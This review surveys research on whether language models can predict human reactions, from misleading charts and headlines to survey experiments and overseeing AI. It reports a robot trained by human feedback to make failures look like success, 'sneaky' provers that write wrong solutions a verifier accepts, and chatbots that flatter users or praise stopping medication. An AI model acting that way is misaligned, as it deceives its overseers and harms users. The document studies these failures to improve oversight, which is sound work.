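Ten models, the newest from 2025, made forecasts. Their average error ranged from 24 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 46 for Llama 3.2. Based on the average results for the 14 kinds of manipulation, always guessing 50% would have been off by about 28 points, and only Gemini did clearly better. Gemini's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the students' results, while most of the other models gave nearly the same forecast for every chart. They overestimated the harm from harmless charts and underestimated the harm from the worst ones. Forecasts of exam difficulty are compressed in the same way.

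Reading charts well did not guarantee good forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions about as well as the students or better, but its forecasts were off by 37 points. Bharti and colleagues did not ask people to make the same forecasts, because they expected people who had been misled by the charts to be unreliable judges. That concern is reasonable for students, but forecasts from professional chart designers would have been a useful baseline.

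The models' own mistakes were a surprisingly good indication of which manipulations mislead people. Bharti and colleagues ranked the 14 manipulations by how much they increased errors among people and among models, and the two rankings put about 80% of pairs in the same order. Ranking manipulations is easier than forecasting the result for a single chart, because it pools ten models and several charts of each kind. Still, the agreement suggests that a record of which charts fool models could be useful alongside their forecasts. The record will become less useful as models make fewer mistakes, just as strong models' exam results are a poor guide to which questions students find hard.

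### Who will believe a headline?

Research on news and rumours deals with the third ability more often, usually through simulated respondents. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used a survey experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, and the rest also saw an AI system's label, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The researchers gave each model a participant's description, a headline and any label that participant saw, then asked it to rate the headline as that person.

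| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher people rate headlines from their own political side than from the other, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that seeing labels explains | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with how labels changed people's ratings, by headline and political group | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

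All three models reproduced the direction of the labels' effect, but only GPT-5.2 came close to its size. A platform that tested its labels on Llama's simulated readers would expect a large effect on people's judgement, but the labels barely affected real readers. The high correlations in the last row are less impressive than they seem, because a model could achieve a high correlation simply by lowering its ratings for headlines labelled inaccurate and raising them for the others.

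Hoq and Weninger cite a larger body of replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, often with larger effects than in people. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect differs between groups or conditions. This makes it harder to use GPT-4 to identify which readers are most at risk. Average ratings also hide how many people believe a claim. An average of 5 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the readers are convinced and half think the headline is nonsense.

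*Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had models predict whether a particular person would judge a claim true or false. With no information about the person, seven models scored an average of 89% on a standard set of headlines but 57% on rumours about news events, where guessing at random would score 50%. Adding the person's age, gender, education or area made the predictions worse. Adding beliefs typical of such people, taken from a large international survey, raised the scores to 91% and 66%, though these figures use whichever kind of belief worked best.

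The 89% may be weak evidence that models can predict who will be fooled. Suppose people judge 85% of headlines correctly. A model that always forecasts the correct answer would score 85%, even though it predicts that nobody believes a false headline. Borah and colleagues found that the models best at telling true claims from false ones were not always the best at predicting people's judgements. A better score would count only the judgements that people got wrong.

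Simulated people can also be too consistent. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had models simulate 1,571 participants in three surveys, two American and one South Korean. The models rated how much they believed false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. Their answers correlated modestly with the real participants' answers.

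Among the real participants, belief in a claim and willingness to share it correlated at 0.34 to 0.61, depending on the survey. The correlation was stronger in the models' simulations. The models also relied heavily on a person's attitudes and habits and gave little weight to whom the person talked to. People will share a claim they don't believe because it is funny or shows which side they are on, so a simulation that misses this would overestimate how much correcting a false claim reduces its spread. Choi and colleagues think such simulations are better for studying how models differ from people than for replacing human participants.

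### True statements that mislead

A human or AI fact-checker can approve a statement that is accurate but misleads most of its readers, such as the leaflet's promise to halve the risk of a stroke.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate truthful answers from deceptive ones. An AI judge that had to label answers as either truthful or deceptive tended to accept those that left out some important information. With a revised prompt, its labels matched human labels better, but it was sometimes too strict. In one case, the background material gave a delivery route a 35% risk of militant checkpoints and added that earlier deliveries had met delays but no serious incidents. The answer disclosed the danger but left out the figure. The judge labeled the answer deceptive with the revised prompt but truthful with the original one, and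 the human annotator also labeled it truthful.

An answer that mentioned only the lack of serious incidents would also be true, but much more likely to mislead. The two answers would leave readers with different beliefs about the route, which neither label measures. So this tests the second ability, scored against an annotator's opinion. To test the third, researchers would have to show each answer to a different group of readers, ask them how dangerous the route is, and see whether a model can predict their estimates.

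### Manipulation that looks like help

Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. *SusBench* and *DECEPTICON* (2025) test whether these designs work on AI agents that browse the web, so they also test the first ability. Chatbots can steer people in similar ways through conversation.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 11 situations to 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each situation had two replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and the researchers asked the users whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

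| What the chatbot did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Became sexually explicit with a child | 31 |
| Slipped in product recommendations | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padded its answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user | 17 |
| Used text from undisclosed sources | 15 |

Many participants mistook the less obvious manipulative behaviour for help. In one situation, the reply warmly praises a user for stopping their medication. One participant called it "heart-warming", and had doubts only after comparing it with the neutral reply. Another read a flattering guess at the user's IQ and said she would assume she really was in the top 1% or 2%. Some saw padding as thoroughness. People probably miss more in everyday use, because they see only one reply and nobody asks them whether it is manipulative.

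Noticing a behaviour also didn't always put people off. One participant knew the IQ estimate was inflated and still preferred it to a vague answer. Some of these behaviours don't mislead anyone, at least in the sense of giving them a false belief. Padding, for example, mostly wastes time, but praise for stopping medication can convince someone that a dangerous decision is wise.

The best evidence on whether models can flag what users miss comes from websites. In *DECEPTICON*, each model that checked screenshots and text caught the dark pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks. Accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) found that an auditing agent did best when the pattern was visible in one place, and worse when it had to compare several pages or notice that something was missing. Its explanations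 were nearly always accurate, so its main fault was overlooking patterns.

A detector that catches only blatant dark patterns has a serious weakness, because the designs people notice may not be the ones that do the most harm. It would often warn people about designs they already resent. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the sign-up rate for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

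DarkBench, a benchmark for chatbots, uses an AI judge to look for behaviour such as flattery and favouring a brand. Shi and colleagues object that it doesn't show what users notice. Their own 11 pairs of replies could test whether a model catches the flattery that half of the participants missed, and whether it can predict that half would miss it.

### What an editor could rely on

A newspaper editor could use a model to check charts and articles before publication. Models can read most ordinary charts better than the public does, so the editor could have one extract a chart's numbers and compare them with the headline. Misleading designs still cause models to make mistakes, but working from a table prevents many of them.

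The editor could also ask for a list of possible tricks. Someone would have to remove the false alarms, and an empty list would not prove that the chart or article was sound. Selective data and omissions are among the faults that models are most likely to miss, and are also the hardest for a reader to see.

There is far less evidence that models have the third ability, which is needed to decide which problems to fix first. One model from 2025 could roughly rank charts by how many students got them wrong, and GPT-5.2 came close to people's average reactions to headlines. Neither result shows that a model can predict what false belief readers will take away.

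## How far can forecasts of human reactions be trusted?

The best evidence that models can forecast people's reactions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. These experiments cover many topics besides difficulty, fairness and deception, but the model still has to predict how people will respond without seeing their answers.

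### Seventy experiments

In 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* how well GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects in nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants in total. The teams that ran the experiments had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results.

An effect is how much a message or other treatment changes the average answer. Ashokkumar and colleagues described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, showed it one version of the material, and had it answer as that person would. They repeated this for many simulated people and each version, then calculated the effect by subtracting one average from the other, instead of asking GPT-4 for it directly.

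Suppose simulated people who read about a flood average 5.2 out of 7 in their support for a new levee, and those who don't average 4.6. The predicted effect of reading is 0.6 points. If real people average 4.4 and 4.1, the true effect is 0.3. The forecast gets the direction right but predicts an effect twice as large as the real one, and both of its averages are too high.

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4's training data could have included some of the results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were not yet public when that data ended. The correlation was still high for these studies (0.90 in the earlier version), so memory of the results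 can't explain the model's success.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, which are a demanding baseline. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the model's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

Language models quickly gained the ability to forecast human reactions. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

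GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. According to Bickley, it predicted effects about twice as large as they really were, an error that the correlation doesn't reflect. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a researcher who planned a study using a forecast twice the true size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Halving every forecast would help on average, but the right correction for the next experiment may be different.

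Correlations were also lower on 15 megastudies, which each tested many treatments at once and together measured 606 effects. Treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal, so their effects are probably closer in size and harder to rank, just as licensing exam questions are harder to rank by difficulty than sums from five years of school. Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so the task seems to be hard for people too.

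### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

A publisher with no experimental results can still check whether a model's simulated readers answer like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether passing such a check means the predicted effects are right. An invented example shows how a model could pass and still get the effects wrong.

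| Share of readers who answer correctly | Original text | Simplified text | Effect of simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Model A | 75% | 79% | +4 points |
| Model B | 62% | 61% | −1 point |

Model A's forecasts are 15 points too optimistic for both texts, so the error cancels out when the texts are compared. Model B's forecasts are never off by more than three points, but a publisher who relied on them would reject the text that helps readers.

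Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 climate-related interventions, such as a statement of the scientific consensus, or were in a control group. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two standard regression formulas to human data.

| Average error, in points out of 100 | Models | Formulas |
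|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models were almost as good as the formulas at predicting answers, but their errors on effects were about twice as large.

Making the models' answers more realistic could make their predictions of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji included answers from similar real respondents in the prompt, the models predicted individuals better, but their errors on effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of what people would do for the environment, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a psychological theory of how values lead to action, reduced the errors on effects in eight of nine combinations, but a developer who compared only individual answers would have preferred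 the first prompt.

Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Noise explains some of the low correlation, because the control group averaged about 82 people per country, too few to measure the real effects precisely. But noise can't explain the gap between the models and the formulas, since Li and Ji scored both against the same human results.

Actions were harder to predict than opinions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among GPT's simulated participants. The theory prompt raised the simulated correlation to 0.75. The models seem to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, a fault similar to the one in the simulations of people sharing false claims.

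These were inexpensive models, and stronger ones might estimate effects better, but a developer can find out only by comparing predicted effects with real ones.

### The right effect with the wrong spread

A model can also predict an average effect correctly while getting the range of responses wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had models take part in nine experiments on business decisions. In one experiment, participants sell widgets for 25 days and decide each morning how many to stock, knowing that the sum of three dice will set the day's demand. People order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers finance it, and the models did too.

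The models reproduced most of the other effects, but their answers often didn't vary as people's did. They missed extreme answers and cases where people split into separate groups. Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a group answers 1 and the other half 7, while every simulated person answers 4, the averages are identical but the distance is 3.

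The spread matters when a decision depends on people far from the average. Suppose students take an average of 40 minutes to finish a test with a 50-minute limit. Almost all of them will finish if the standard deviation is 3 minutes, but about a fifth will run out of time if it is 12. A model that predicted the average perfectly could still lead an exam board to set an unfair limit.

Asking the models to reason step by step improved the spread of their answers in some experiments and worsened it in others. Adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, helped more consistently and sometimes let a small open model match a larger commercial one. But randomness is a crude substitute for human variety, because it can widen the range of answers without showing which people would give the extreme ones.

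The successful effects in this study are weaker evidence than those in the *Nature* study because the nine original papers appeared between 2000 and 2016, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of the findings.

### Why one item or one group is harder

Models are well suited to ranking treatments by their average effect. Averaging over hundreds of people removes individual quirks, and subtracting one group's average from another's removes any error that affects both equally. A correlation also hides errors of scale, such as predictions of difficulty that fall in too narrow a range. A forecast that 70% of students will answer a particular question correctly has none of these advantages.

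A model may be better at predicting which of two charts will mislead more readers than at predicting how many readers either one will mislead. Even the comparison can be unreliable, because the difference in how many readers two reasonable designs mislead may be smaller than the model's typical error.

Comparing subgroups is harder still. To predict that a warning works better on young readers than on old ones, a model has to estimate four averages correctly, one with the warning and one without it for each group. Predicting the effect on a single group takes only two. If the errors in all four are independent and equally large, the error in the comparison is about 1.4 times the error in either group's effect. The true difference between groups is also often smaller than the effects themselves. This fits the psychology replications described earlier, in which GPT-4 reproduced far fewer interactions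 than main effects.

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Both faults could arise if every simulated member of a group gives the group's typical answer, because disagreement within groups would disappear and the gaps between groups would widen. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US political survey and also found weaknesses with subgroups and severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

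Giving a model more information about each person has not solved the problem. A "digital twin" is a model that is given a person's earlier survey answers, interviews or other personal information in its prompt and predicts how that person would respond (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026). *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which such twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were supposed to represent.

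*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer to live. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model can pass this test by always picking the popular option, as with majority-copying in the fairness experiments. If 70% of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it matches 70% of them, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result is useful for learning what most people prefer, but it doesn't show that the model can tell who will disagree with the majority.

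### Training on real reactions

Developers usually train chatbots to give good answers, but a typical person's answer may be careless, biased or wrong. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained models directly on people's responses. Its dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 US survey experiments. Each training example describes a person, the material they saw and the question, and the model learns to give that person's answer.

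On experiments left out of the training, the best of the resulting SOCRATES models produced distributions of answers 26% closer to people's than the original Qwen model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. (The conference abstract by Kolluri and colleagues gives the first figure as 36%.) The improvement was 71% when the model had trained on some versions of an experiment and had to predict responses to the others. Similarly, the exam research found that results from the same test were among the most useful information a forecaster could have.

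The 26% figure comes from experiments that weren't used in fine-tuning, but Qwen's original training data may have included some of their results, since all 210 experiments came from one public archive. The experiments also shared a format and a national population, which makes them easier to predict than, for example, a study of Korean schoolchildren using an app. The study's two main scores measure how closely answers match within each version of an experiment. By Li and Ji's argument, a closer match there doesn't establish that the model predicts the differences between versions any better.

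*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model called Chiron could predict the direction of effects in experiments. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 published experiments. Researchers seldom release individual answers from experiments, so for the experiments they generated virtual participants whose answers reproduced the published averages, spreads and effects. In 15 other experiments, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of about 90% of 42 effects.

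Effect sizes here are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Across 25 effects from eight of the test experiments, Chiron's average error was 0.22, while leading general-purpose models had average errors of 1.25 to 3.90. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.8 is large, so even the lowest of the general-purpose models' average errors was bigger than a large effect.

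Much of the gap may come from the spread of the answers. Suppose a message raises people's average rating by half a point and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so *d* is 0.33. If a model predicts the same increase but its simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, its *d* is 2.5. A good part of Chiron's advantage may therefore come from more realistic variety in its answers rather than better predictions of which messages work. Chiron's error is still big enough to hide an effect of 0.2, which counts as small but is often worth knowing about.

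Chiron also predicted individuals better than the general models, with an average accuracy of 0.50 across 29 kinds of questionnaire and behaviour, compared with 0.39 to 0.42. As with SOCRATES, its test experiments were held out of training but had already been published. The *Nature* study's check on unpublished results is stronger in this respect. Registering the forecasts before any participant had answered would be stronger still.

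### How much human data is a forecast worth?

A manager deciding whether to pay for a trial could ask how many people's data a language model replaces. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) calls this number the model's equivalent sample size. It is the number of human cases a conventional statistical program must be trained on to predict as well as the language model.

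In one study using a long-running survey of American households, a model predicted hourly wages about as well as a program trained on 20 cases, and home ownership about as well as one trained on 600. These are facts about people's lives rather than reactions, but an exam board could apply the same method to its retired questions. If a simple program trained on 30 of them matched the model, the model would add little to what the board could learn from its own records. The result depends on the program chosen for comparison, so the board should use a good one.

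### Correcting a forecast with a small human sample

Human results can also correct a model's forecasts directly. Suppose a publisher has a large collection of texts and wants to know the average share of readers who understand them. A model makes a prediction for every text, and the publisher tests a random sample on real readers. The corrected estimate is

average prediction for all texts + average of (human result − prediction) for the tested texts

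Suppose the model predicts 74% comprehension over the whole collection. On 50 randomly chosen texts, it predicts 72%, but real readers reach 61%. The model overestimates comprehension of those texts by 11 points, so the corrected estimate for the collection is 74 − 11 = 63%.

The model rates the 50 chosen texts as slightly harder than the rest (72% against 74%). The correction therefore raises the readers' figure from 61% to 63%, to allow for a sample that is harder by chance. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how well the model distinguishes hard texts from easy ones. If its predictions are nearly unrelated to the results, the adjustment mostly adds noise. The publisher can reduce this risk by giving the adjustment less weight. At half weight, the estimate would be 62%.

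Testing *n* texts and using the model's predictions gives about as much precision as testing *n*/(1 − r²) texts without the model, where r is the correlation between predictions and results. This assumes that the collection is very large and the predictions are given the best weight.

| Correlation | What 50 tested texts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 139 |

If the model's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual results, like the better forecasts for medical questions, the publisher could run 50 tests instead of 60 with about the same precision. If comprehension varied between texts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for 50 texts would be about 5.5 points without the model and 5.1 with it. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 3.3 points.

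Under certain conditions, the basic estimate has no systematic bias, even if the model is badly wrong. The publisher must pick the tested texts at random from the same collection, because a model that is 11 points too optimistic about short news items may be 30 points too optimistic about contracts. The model must make all its predictions in the same way, without having seen or trained on the human results used to correct it. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire commercial models without notice, so the publisher should collect every prediction from one version. The readers must also resemble the intended audience, and the publisher must test their comprehension, not just ask whether they understood.

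The method corrects the average across texts but doesn't correct the estimate for each text. Of two texts that the model rates at 74%, one may really be at 90% and the other at 30%. An estimate for people reading in a second language would need a separate random sample of those readers' results.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend this approach to randomised experiments. Researchers collect predictions for everyone and real outcomes for only some participants, then use both to estimate the effect of a treatment. In the simplest case, they correct the average in each group and subtract. Van Loon and Kanopka show that under stated design conditions such estimates are unbiased even in small samples, and they provide software to help researchers divide a budget between predictions and people.

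### Finding where a model is stricter than people

The average correction also doesn't show whether a model is wrong everywhere by the same amount or only on certain questions. An extension of the Rasch model can separate the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech, using a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target. For each step up the answer scale, the formula is

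log-odds of the higher answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that step

Here "severity" means a rater's reluctance to give the more hateful answer. To compare models with people, the researchers first fitted the formula to the human ratings. They then kept the values for the comments and questions fixed and estimated each model's severity on that human scale.

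Severity rose with general capability across 33 models (correlation 0.52). A team that replaced an old moderation model with a stronger one could therefore see fewer comments labelled hateful even if users behaved the same.

How severely the models rated comments also depended on the question. In a separate analysis, nine leading models put the comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But their threshold for rating a comment as dehumanising, or as a call for violence or genocide, was far higher than people's. Their ratings also shifted with the order of the questions and the group that a comment targeted, and a single agreement score would have hidden most of these differences.

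Sachdeva and Boudol asked the models for their own ratings, not for forecasts of how people would rate. The same analysis would work on forecasts if teachers and models both predicted how many students would fail each question. If a model underestimated failures only on fractions questions, an exam board would know to try those questions on students instead of relying on the model's forecasts.

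## Would this ability help people supervise AI?

Developers use human ratings both to train AI systems and to check them, so raters' mistakes can end up in the finished system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes rated the hand highly when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. If the developers had predicted this mistake, they could have added a second camera. Without such a prediction, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may train a system to make failures look like successes.

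### What overseers miss

People who check an AI's work usually know that it is right more often than not, which can make them too ready to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right for three of the four that each person saw.

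People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-3.5's direct answers. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Judging by their overall accuracy, they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that was wrong but consistent.

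In the second experiment, people had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. Before the research, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Their final accuracy was about 74%. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to look up, but it did not improve their accuracy.

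Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer often contains several true statements, and finding support for one of them can make people more confident in the conclusion. But online sources may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, both higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answers lowered people's scores.

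Experienced teachers also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), an AI judge scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they counted only the 26 changes that a viewer could recognise as wrong from the video itself. The participants knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not that the researchers had planted some.

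The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point ones. If one in ten of an AI judge's scores were wrong, experts reviewing 100 scores at these rates would make about four justified objections and nine unjustified ones, and would miss about six errors.

The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing a planted error. Dong and colleagues treat this as a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, but someone who has already scored a video accurately has no reason to change the score because of a bad suggestion. Asking people for their own judgement before showing them a suggestion may be a useful safeguard, at least when they know the subject. All 12 experts accepted a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake the AI judge spotted.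 One expert admitted not knowing enough biology to tell.

Raters who can't check an answer properly have to rely on other cues. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long, formally structured answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the content was wrong. One question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini's answer correctly stated that there was no such charter but still listed "changes" to it, and none of the evaluators reported the problem. All three evaluators belonged to the research team and the analysis is mostly qualitative, so the study suggests which cues mislead raters but does not show how often this happens.

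### Sending likely misses to a second check

A model that predicts people's mistakes could help overseers decide what to check again, which is the easiest use to try. It could also help them decide which explanations to show and how to interpret ratings.

Suppose reviewers approve 100 AI answers, 8 of which are wrong, and there is time to check 25 again. A random 25 will include 2 of the wrong answers on average. If a model instead ranks the answers by how likely each is to contain an error the reviewers missed, its top 25 could include 5 of them.

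The second reviewers won't catch every error they reach. If they notice 44% of those errors, as the experts who judged the teaching videos did, they will catch about two with the ranking and one without it. They also need to know things that the first reviewers didn't. A thirteenth teacher would probably have missed the biology mistake too, but a biologist would have caught it.

The ranking has to combine the chance that the AI is wrong with the chance that people won't notice, as in this invented example.

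| Answer | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that reviewers miss the error, if there is one | Chance of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with every step shown | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Fluent legal summary with many references | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The legal summary is a better choice for a second check than the calculation. It is less likely to be wrong, but reviewers would probably miss any mistake in it. A system would choose the calculation if it considered only the AI's accuracy and did not predict how likely reviewers were to miss a mistake.

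None of the studies described so far tested whether a model can predict which errors reviewers will miss. The teaching-video judge found an error that people had missed, but it did not predict that they would miss it. The phone-app experiment came closer, because models that rated how confusing each screen was flagged screens that had confused people more often than they flagged other screens. An organisation could test this directly by planting errors in its own review queue, recording which ones reviewers miss, and checking whether a model ranks those as the most likely to be missed. It should also pick a few items for a second check at random, because otherwise it would never learn about missed errors that the model ranks near the bottom.

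### Choosing explanations that people can check

An overseer could also ask an AI for several explanations of the same answer and use the one that makes a mistake easiest to spot. This may not be the most convincing one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score that shows the difference:

advantage of truth = log(belief when the AI argues for the true answer) − log(belief when it argues for a false one)

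"Belief" is the probability a judge gives to whichever answer the AI defends. If the judge gives 0.8 to a truthful AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the score is 0.29, using natural logarithms. The next table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

| Style of explanation | Belief in a true answer | Belief in a false answer | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished essay | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
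| Short steps, each with a source | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The essay is more persuasive in both cases, so a model that predicted only persuasiveness would choose it. But the essay gives the AI hardly any reason to be truthful, because people believe it almost as much when it is wrong. To choose well, a model has to predict how people would react to explanations of both true and false answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also explain why the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, but will be no help when the AI is wrong. The same problem affects the confirmation-bias experiments, where accepting every answer would have scored 75%.

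In a small demonstration with 100 school maths questions, debates between two AIs gave truth the largest advantage. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer, a simplified stand-in for RLHF, gave truth no more advantage than letting the judge decide alone. When the judge could also question that AI, the result was worse. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so these results may not apply to people. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to GPT-3.5. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

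Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to check, instead of choosing among finished ones. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which one model (the prover) writes answers and another (the verifier) learns to judge them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school maths in 2024. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. They then retrained the verifier on both. As the models' training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

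The small verifier served as a rough prediction of what a hurried person could check, and it was good enough to make correct solutions clearer to people. A model trained on people's mistakes might predict this better. But it would have to predict how well people can check an explanation, and none of the studies of explanations described earlier tested such predictions.

### Correcting for what the rater could not see

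Lang and Forré propose a more ambitious use, which is to work out what raters value from ratings that rest on mistaken beliefs. Their starting point is that a rater judges what they believe the AI did. They describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the rater gives each feature a fixed worth:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its worth)

rating = sum of (strength the rater believes each feature has × its worth)

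Both formulas use the same worths. A developer who knows the ratings and the beliefs behind them can therefore calculate the worths from the second formula, then use them in the first to find the value of what the AI actually did.

Suppose a rater scores three programs, and each feature has a strength of 1 if it is present and 0 if not.

| Program | What it is really like | What the rater believes | Rating |
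|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 5 |
| B | Works, has a security flaw | Works | 5 |
| C | Works, has a security flaw | Works, has a security flaw | 1 |

A developer who ignored the rater's beliefs would see two flawed programs rated 5 and 1, and might conclude that such a program is worth the average, 3. The ratings differ because the rater believed that Program C had a flaw and that Program B did not. Program A's rating shows that working is worth 5. Program C's rating shows that working and having a flaw are together worth 1, so a flaw is worth −4. Program B also works and has a flaw, so it is worth 1, although the rater gave it 5.

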